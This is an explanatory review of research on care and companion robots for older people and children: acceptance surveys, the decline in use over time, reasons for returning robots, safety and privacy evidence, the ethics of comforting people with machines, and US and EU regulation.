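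*Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* (Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra, 2026) surveyed 235 people, mostly around Lisbon. They were much more willing to have a robot do the housework or shopping, or handle their medication, than bathe them, dress them or help them use the toilet. The youngest adults reported more fear and discomfort than older generations, whereas in the Swiss sample younger adults were the most accepting. The Swiss sample is far more representative, so it is better evidence of how acceptance varies with age.

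Some people may prefer physical help from a machine because they don't like to trouble a person. *Effectiveness of Social Behaviors for Autonomous Wheelchair Robot to Support Elderly People* cites Japanese surveys in which more than 60% of older people had a positive view of robots that give physical assistance. It suggests that they are less hesitant to ask a robot for help than to ask a human carer.

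### Where older people and carers disagree

In August and September 2026, Kyung Hee University in Seoul ran separate surveys of older people and care workers, reported in The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026). Among 104 people aged 65 or over living in the community, 32.7% wanted a robot to check on their safety in the bathroom, 30.8% wanted help getting to the bathroom at night, and 30.8% wanted help with problems of cognitive decline, such as leaving the gas on or wandering. The 115 nursing home workers most wanted help moving people, for instance from a bed to a wheelchair, a task they rated as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 out of 100.

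The two groups disagree partly because older people who live at home mostly don't need lifting yet. The groups' wishes also overlap on falls, since the function workers wanted most often (39.1%) was support for residents while they walk. But their wishes conflict over touch, because a robot that moves people has to hold them, and 31.7% of the older people worried about a robot touching their body. More (41.3%) expected the robot to be hard to use, and 29.8% feared they would have fewer visitors.

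Care workers are often less keen than older people on robots as companions. In *UNRAQ*, a study of a questionnaire about social robots, 62.2% of caregivers thought a robot could be a useful companion for an older person, compared with 70.7% of other respondents. *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots* found the same pattern among older people and their professional caregivers after they had met a humanoid robot.

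In dementia care, caregivers can view a robot more favorably than the people they care for. *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* describes a study in which 73% of caregivers reported positive interactions with a robot, but only 43% of the people with dementia did. A relative's opinion is therefore a poor substitute for asking the person who will live with the robot.

There is less evidence about parents and teachers. Parents in the study by Xu and colleagues struggled to get their children to talk about school and to keep track of messages from the school. They found the robot helpful with both the conversations and the reminders. One family left after the interviews because it didn't feel it needed the help. The four teachers in the Tanzanian maths study wanted a tutor for after class, not a replacement for themselves. Tavares de Carvalho and colleagues note that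 Europeans have more reservations about robots in childcare and eldercare than about robots at work.

### How fast use falls

The Hyodol doll records every stroke, hand squeeze and quiz, so researchers can measure use directly from its logs. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first 60 days of use by 64 older South Koreans between late 2017 and early 2019. For 51 of them (80%), physical interaction with the doll fell sharply within 21 days. For the other 13, it fell more gradually. Use of the doll's exercises, games and stories fell faster. For 49 people it dropped steeply after five days, and by day 41 even the most active users were using little of this content.

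Hardly anyone stopped using the doll suddenly. The 51 people whose interaction fell fastest still used it on about half of the days, compared with about three-quarters for the other 13. But the study probably overstates how much people kept using the doll. Yoo and colleagues started with 80 people and left out those whose doll had sensor faults or who didn't finish the surveys, and people who had given up on the doll were probably less likely to finish.

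These figures are some of the best direct evidence for the novelty effect. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies that put social robots in real homes and found the same trend, with users losing their initial interest once they knew what the robot could do. In the American family study, use fell within the week, although the main school activities held up better than extras such as jokes and dances.

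Interest can also recover. A Dutch team placed 70 robots in homes for up to six months and questioned the users six times. In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk report that users' opinion of the robot fell at first and later rose. They attribute the rise to familiarity, since people often come to like things they see a lot. The average may also have risen because people who disliked the robot had stopped using it.

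Participants' interest hardly faded in the Australian trial of PARO or in the month-long study of autistic American children playing with a robot at home, but researchers set the schedule in both. Older people who live alone with a Hyodol decide for themselves each time whether to pick it up.

Reports from users and families are much less reliable than logs. In a study by Meng and colleagues, guardians estimated that 16 of the 19 autistic children who kept their robot used it daily or almost daily, but the robot kept no logs to check this against. Nobody seems to have published logs of how often teachers use a robot after the researchers leave the school.

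### Why people return a robot or stop using it

The Korean American study is unusual because it asked everyone who returned the doll why they did so. The table lists the most common reasons, and people could name more than one.

| Reason | Returned within a week (6 people) | Returned after four months (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Too busy to interact with it | 4 | 1 |
| Its sounds were a nuisance | 2 | 5 |
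| It would suit somebody else better | 2 | 4 |
| Dissatisfied with its recorded messages | 0 | 4 |
| Health too poor to interact with it | 0 | 3 |

Difficulty of use was hardly a factor in whether people kept the doll. Those who returned it rated it nearly as easy to use as those who kept it did (4.3 against 4.7 out of 5), but much less warm and competent. One woman had adored it until she noticed that it repeated itself, and "then I realize it's a robot," she said. Another turned it off because it talked over the television.

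It is harder to predict who will keep a robot. Lee and colleagues write that the people who kept the doll spent more hours alone, but their table shows the opposite, with 13 hours a day for those who kept it and 19 for those who returned it. Those who kept it tended to hear from their children less, and nine of the 24 had a diagnosis of depression, compared with none of the 11 who returned it. In South Korea, the heaviest users were mostly women over 80 who spent more time alone, but none of those differences remained statistically significant after Yoo and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Both samples are too small for a local government to use in deciding who should get a robot.

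In 11 of the 39 studies that Karaosmanoglu and colleagues reviewed, people felt that the robot was for somebody worse off than themselves. Faults and poor performance, such as failed speech recognition, came up in 23 studies, and robots that fell short of expectations in 20. Privacy came up in seven and cost in four. These counts show how many studies mentioned a problem, not how many people stopped using the robot because of it. Cost may have come up rarely only because participants in such studies seldom pay for the robot.

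The dolls in both Hyodol studies relied on recorded speech. Language models should make such robots less repetitive, but they won't help someone who finds a talking doll noisy. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes interviews in London and Osaka about a companion robot with an LLM. People liked the idea of its company but complained of slow replies, poor turn-taking and shallow conversation.

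### What keeps a robot in use

In their Dutch home study, *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk conclude that people accept a robot at first because it is enjoyable and easy to use, but keep using it only if it does something useful.

To be useful, a robot often has to fit into a person's routine. In *A robot in the living room*, Zafrani and Nimrod followed very old people who had a robotic personal trainer at home. Some built its exercises into their day, and others used it only now and then. The scoping review describes a two-month study of 60 older people who lived alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. The robot group improved more on isolation, loneliness and depression, and said in interviews that the robot had restored some routine to their lives. However, Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found that people's daily schedules hindered use in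 11 studies and helped it in seven.

Encouragement or guidance from family and friends also helped in 11 of the 39 home studies, while their disapproval hindered use in six. Jin and colleagues found that social robots worked best when caregivers took part and sessions had a clear structure. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* reports on five women aged 85 to 90, with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, who were given RoBoHoN, a small talking robot. The women ran it themselves, with occasional help from caregivers or the research team. After 18 months, four of the five wanted to keep using it, although their scores on psychological scales had not consistently improved. Five people are too few to show that the occasional help was why they wanted to continue.

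Someone also has to fix the robot when it breaks. The Korean American participants could get help from two members of the research team throughout the four months, and only one person gave a malfunction as a reason for returning the doll. People who buy the robot themselves may not have that help.

Language mattered especially to these immigrants, many of whom had few chances to speak Korean. The doll sang Korean songs, told folk tales and played scripture that matched the owner's religion. But speaking Korean wasn't enough for two people, who returned the doll because its advice was for life in South Korea and they needed information about life in America.

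No trial seems to have given all participants the same robot but only some of them regular help, quick repairs or local content. Without such a trial, it is hard to separate the effect of this support from the effect of having a helpful visitor.

### Do Japanese users accept robots more readily?

*Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* cites comparisons that found more positive attitudes to care robots in Japan than in Ireland or Finland. People often attribute Japanese friendliness to robots to the country's culture. The researchers who made the comparisons credited Japan's familiarity with robots, its more advanced industry and its government's support. They also mentioned culture, but did not explain how it would have this effect. A survey of Jewish Israelis found that people with a more collectivist outlook were more negative about robots, which does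 not fit easily with the popular explanation that collectivist societies welcome them.

*A comparative study to elucidate factors explaining willingness to use home-care robots* (Ide, Suwa and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers gathered in 2018 and 2019 from 525 people in Japan, 163 in Ireland and 170 in Finland. In all three countries, people were more willing to use a robot if they followed news about robots, had a good impression of them and would help to develop them. The countries differed in the details, with Japanese respondents caring about convenience and help with moving around, Irish respondents about alerts to the family, and Finnish respondents about design.

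Ide and colleagues argue that Japanese culture has been adapting to robots, which government, industry and universities promote heavily, and that the Japanese aren't born liking them. National averages from this survey would also be misleading, because differences between countries would partly reflect respondents' occupations. Home-care professionals made up 60% of the Japanese respondents, compared with 33% of the Irish and 39% of the Finns.

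People's use of robots supports the belief even less. In Japan, companies stopped developing or selling several much-publicised care robots because the robots couldn't meet care providers' needs, and heavily advertised robots failed to sell in Finland too. The Japanese care home that James Wright studied gave up all three of its robots. No study seems to have compared logs of the same robot in Japan and elsewhere.

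The closest comparison is between older people in South Korea and Korean Americans, who shared a language and much of their culture and were given the same doll, Hyodol. Most participants in an earlier South Korean study kept their free Hyodol, while 17 of the 41 Korean Americans returned theirs, several so that someone in greater need could have it.

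## What can go wrong, and what do the safety rules cover?

People who return a companion robot usually complain that it is noisy or repetitive, not that it hurt them. But researchers have rarely looked for harm systematically. Kim and Jeon combined results for seven outcomes from trials of social robots, none of which was a count of injuries or other adverse events.

### How often studies record harm

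An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a participant during a study, whether or not the treatment caused it. Drug trials have to record these events, but robot studies often don't. *Embodied robots in rehabilitation-oriented interventions for older adults*, a review from August 2026, found that studies reported adverse events and withdrawals poorly. Some did not separate problems with the robot from a patient's other medical complications. According to the review, missing reports should not be taken as evidence that nothing went wrong.

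*Robot‐Assisted Upper‐Limb Rehabilitation After Stroke* covers studies of robots that exercise a patient's arm. Only 18 of the studies gave any information about adverse events, and 37 gave none. Most of the recorded events were mild, such as tiredness or a sore shoulder, but one person had a minor seizure and stopped the training. These robots move people's limbs, so their researchers had more reason to look for injuries than researchers testing a companion robot such as a robotic seal.

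One study of a social robot, *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* (2026), did assess safety by having staff rate how much they had experienced collisions, accidents and feeling unsafe. Staff reported no adverse events caused by the robot. The typical rating for collisions was 1 in two units but 3 in the short-stay unit, so the robot probably did bump into things there. The robot was present in both periods the researchers compared, so the study can't show whether the units were safer without it.

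A Danish trial of a robot that helps older hospital patients exercise has stricter safety rules. Its protocol, *ROBot-assisted physical training of older patients during acUte hospitaliSaTion*, requires staff to record every adverse event, stop training after any bad reaction and report serious events to the Danish Medicines Agency. Researchers testing a companion robot could keep the same kind of record with little extra work.

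Even careful trials can miss uncommon injuries. If nobody in a group of *n* people is hurt, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The average trial in Kim and Jeon's review had about 36 people in the robot group, so if nobody in a group that size was hurt, the true rate could still be as high as about 8%.

### Contact, falls and batteries

Nobody seems to keep a public count of injuries from care robots, and the best-known accidents involved other kinds of robot. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping centre knocked down a 16-month-old boy and ran over his foot. In 2022 a chess-playing robot arm broke a seven-year-old's finger at a tournament in Moscow after he reached for the board too soon. Both robots were moving normally when a child got in the way, which is also likely to happen in a nursery or a family home.

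The main warning sign from care homes is that Japanese homes that adopted mobility robots had more falls, although the robots may not have caused them. Most other physical dangers, such as a humanoid falling on someone or freezing while lifting them, are still predictions, because too few people live with such machines for anyone to know how often this would happen.

Soft robots can carry germs. Hannah Bradwell and her colleagues swabbed several robot animals after four care-home residents had handled them for 20 minutes. Most had more microbes on them than the researchers considered acceptable, but ordinary cleaning reduced the microbes to an acceptable level.

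Any device with a lithium battery can catch fire, which would be especially dangerous if a frail person were holding it on their lap. There seem to be no published reports of a companion robot injuring a resident this way. The FDA classes PARO as a biofeedback device, and its *Total Product Life Cycle* page for that category shows one recall, in August 2024, of another company's product.

### Wrong advice and missed emergencies

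The clearest evidence that people act on a robot's mistakes comes from the Tanzanian maths pupils who gave up right answers because a robot disagreed. An older person might defer in the same way to a robot that named the wrong dose of a medicine. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists risks that experts on dementia technology had raised, including overreliance, frustration at the robot's errors and confusion about where the voice is coming from. These are the experts' worries, and the list doesn't show how often such problems happen. The companies that run talking robots could count wrong answers from their logs, but they don't seem to have published any figures.

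A robot can also miss an emergency, or report so many false ones that relatives stop responding. If a robot wrongly reports a fall once a month and its owner really falls once every two years, the family would get 24 false alarms for every real fall. A robot that reports nothing could also be dangerous if relatives phone less often because they assume it would alert them to a problem.

### Cameras, microphones and remote operators

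Strangers have seen into homes through household robots. In 2022 it emerged that images from test versions of the Roomba vacuum, including one of a woman on the toilet, had reached online groups used by the workers who labelled them. The maker said the testers had agreed to share their data. In 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through their speakers. Talking toys have also exposed children's conversations.

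A care robot would see and hear more than a robot vacuum because it would be there when someone washes, dresses or talks about their worries. Sometimes a person is watching or listening by design, as in the Tokyo loneliness trial and the remote sessions that owners of the humanoid NEO can book. A visitor or a confused spouse may not know about a session the owner has booked.

The person being monitored may also disagree with the people who want the monitoring. Jenkins and Draper (2015) describe such tensions between older people, their relatives and their professional carers in *Care Monitoring and Companionship*. Some people prefer a machine to a person. Many of the older people in Seoul who wanted a robot to check on them in the bathroom would presumably find a person there more intrusive. Dementia makes consent harder, because someone who agrees to a camera in the morning may forget about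 it by evening.

### Emotional dependence

A few people have missed their robots badly, such as the man in Seoul whose Hyodol doll was away for repairs. A robot may also replace some human company, as it may have done for the autistic children who kept theirs at home.

Such cases don't show how common dependence is. Most Hyodol users soon lost interest, so boredom is probably a more common problem than attachment. Robots that converse better could change that. The people most likely to become attached are those with the fewest alternatives.

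### Less time with people

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the Hands of Machines*, point out that when a robot saves labour, a care home can either give each resident better care with the same staff or look after the same residents with fewer staff. They expected managers to cut staff, because staff made up 75–80% of the running costs of Australian homes for people with high needs.

Sparrow and Sparrow include cleaning robots in this warning. For some older people, the cleaner is one of the few people they talk to all week. Telling a cleaner where to put a chair also gives a resident some control over their life, and Sparrow and Sparrow argue that this matters partly because another person takes the wish seriously. A robot could move the chair, but it would not give the resident that recognition.

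So far, the Japanese surveys don't show the predicted job cuts. But they counted employees, not the time employees spent with residents, and some care workers who used monitoring systems visited residents' rooms less often. Some residents will have slept better as a result, while others may have lost their only conversation of the night. To tell which happened, a home would need to record how long staff spend talking to each resident before and after it installs the monitoring system.

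### Is it wrong to comfort someone with a machine?

Sparrow and Sparrow also object to companion robots that work as intended. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In most cases, a companion robot comforts someone only because that person believes, perhaps unconsciously, that it cares about them.
2. The robot does not care about them, so the belief is false.
3. Setting out to give someone a false belief is wrong, even if the belief comforts them.
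4. It is therefore wrong to give people robots to make them feel cared for.

Sparrow and Sparrow defend the third premise by asking what people want from life. Most people want to have friends, not merely to believe they do. Most would also refuse to move permanently into a simulated life, even if it were happier than their real one. They argue that a resident whose happiness depends on an illusion is no better off, however cheerful she looks. In *Robots in aged care* (2015), Sparrow restates the case in terms of objective welfare instead of happiness.

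The first premise, that robots deceive people, is the easiest to test, and the evidence is mixed. In *Robotic misinformation in dementia care*, Persson, Thunman and colleagues (2024) watched residents with dementia meet robot animals. Some residents treated the robots as living, some as objects and some as something in between. In *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 studies and could not establish which features of a robot mislead people. Part of the difficulty is that philosophers disagree about what counts as deception. On one narrow definition, a robot deceives only people who think it is a real human or animal. Broader definitions also include robots that appear to have feelings they don't have.

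The Australian PARO trial also gives some reason to doubt the first premise, because a switched-off seal did about as well as the working one on pleasure and agitation. If most of the comfort came from believing the seal responded with affection, the working seal should have done much better. People can enjoy holding something soft without thinking it loves them. The trial isn't conclusive, though, since a resident with severe dementia might also mistake a motionless seal for a live one.

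Sparrow and Sparrow accept that people who aren't deceived might enjoy a robot. They compare it to an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for company. On this reading, a care home does nothing wrong by offering a robot as entertainment, as long as it doesn't offer one in place of a visitor.

Others reject the third premise, at least in dementia care, where carers already use some deception. Wang and colleagues describe a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping. They also describe Dresser's ranking, in which distraction and going along with a mistaken belief are milder, and outright lies are a last resort to prevent harm. In *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, care professionals gave more weight to a robot's effect on residents' wellbeing than to the deception.

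Companion robots also have a precedent in the dolls that many homes give to residents with dementia. *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* (2026) reports that people have likened robot pets to this doll therapy. Most Australian homes don't let residents keep live animals, which can carry disease, and the usual drugs for agitation have harmful side effects. So anyone who refuses a distressed resident a robot on principle has to say what they would offer instead.

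These replies work better when the illusion soothes people than when it upsets them. In the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, one resident thought a robot dog was dead because it had stopped moving, and another asked whether a robot cat was injured because she had never seen it walk. A carer can change the story if a white lie causes distress, but most robot pets can't detect the distress they cause.

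People asked in advance often dislike the idea of being fooled. Berridge and colleagues asked 825 American adults how they would feel if they had dementia and their main carer let them believe that a talking robot was a real human. About 69% were uncomfortable, including 73% of those aged 65 or over and 64% of younger people. The sample was almost entirely white and unusually well educated, and letting someone believe a robot is human is a greater deception than giving them a robot seal. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, older people also objected when researchers raised the idea of giving the robot Pepper a relative's voice.

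Much of the deception comes from staff, who could avoid it and still use the robot. In one study that Wang and colleagues describe, staff told each participant that CuDDler was a robotic bear and asked whether they would like to get to know it. In another, staff and an experimenter treated a robot like a human baby and asked residents to look after it. *We Need To Talk About Deception* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2021) focuses on harmful deception and proposes legislation and a framework for assessing sensitive uses of robots.

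Sparrow and Sparrow propose a test that doesn't depend on settling the philosophical questions. A representative group of older people would hear from roboticists and their critics, then vote on whether they wanted robots. The organisers would have to offer realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from a person, and not just a choice between a robot and nothing, because the answer would depend heavily on the comparison, as it does in a trial.

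### What the rules require

| Rule | Status and dates | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a revision in final draft by June 2026 | Safety of robots outside industry and medicine |
| US biofeedback device rule | In force | PARO and other biofeedback devices |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Safety of machines sold in the EU |
| EU AI Act, ban on emotion recognition | In force since 2 February 2025 | Schools and workplaces |
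| EU AI Act, other emotion recognition | High-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 | Most other settings, including residents of care homes |

ISO 13482 is a voluntary international standard that companies can follow to show that a robot is safe. The 2014 edition covered "personal care robots", including machines that carry people. The revision covers "service robots", according to DIN's *Robotics*, a page from the German standards body. ISO says the new edition sets safety requirements for physical contact between people and robots but isn't intended for medical uses. The draft described in iTeh's *Robotics* (2024) sets no requirements for carrying people. If the final text keeps that exclusion, a company may not be able to use the standard to show that its robot can safely carry residents to the bathroom.

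PARO's regulatory status in the United States is less impressive than it sounds. AIST's *PARO Robots* (2019) describes the seal as a Class II (moderate-risk) medical device, certified by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2009. The federal rule, reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 882.5050*, defines a biofeedback device as one that lets patients see or hear their own physiological signals, such as muscle activity, so that they can learn to control those signals. PARO fits this definition loosely, because it reacts mainly to touch and sound.

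Makers of Class II devices usually have to notify the FDA before selling a device and show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often doesn't require a trial. The rule exempts battery-powered prescription biofeedback devices for relaxation training and muscle re-education from this step. *PARO Robot* (2020), an entry in the government's AccessGUDID device database, lists much broader uses for PARO, including depression, pain and wandering in people with dementia, and gives no premarket submission number. The FDA page shows reviews of three other makers' biofeedback devices but none of PARO, though the page may not go back to 2009. PARO's certification is therefore not evidence that the FDA examined whether the seal reduces agitation.

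In Europe, the Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, says the regulation responds to new risks from autonomous mobile machines and AI. Machines sold before 20 January 2027 must meet the older rules, according to the firm. The new law requires makers to deal with dangerous contact and the psychological stress of being near a machine. An independent body must check some safety functions that rely on machine learning.

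In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the main requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the Machinery Regulation as now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Software performs a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so software that only provides convenience or assistance doesn't count.

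The AI Act still bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their face or voice, in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A tutoring robot therefore can't read pupils' faces to judge whether they are bored. It can respond when a child says "I'm bored", because it is using the child's words rather than biometric data. A care home is also a workplace, so a robot there generally can't infer the moods of staff. It can infer residents' moods, but from December 2027 its maker will have to meet the high-risk requirements, which include managing risks and allowing human oversight.

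### A talking companion that nobody has to test

Suppose a company sells a tabletop robot that uses an LLM to chat with lonely older people. It has a motorised head but can't lift or carry anyone. The company markets it for companionship and doesn't claim that it treats depression or any other illness, so it would probably not count as a medical device in the United States or Europe.

If the EU counts the robot as a machine because its head moves, the company has to make sure that it won't trap a finger or give someone an electric shock. The robot's conversation doesn't count as a safety function. The AI Act requires the company to make clear that users are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious, but users who know this can still believe that the robot cares about them. General product safety law also forbids dangerous products.

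None of these rules requires the company to show that the robot reduces loneliness or to run a trial before selling it. Advertising law requires evidence for factual claims, but regulators usually check only after a product is on sale. If the company claimed to treat depression, medical device rules would probably apply. The company therefore has a legal reason to promise companionship instead, and that promise is also harder to disprove.
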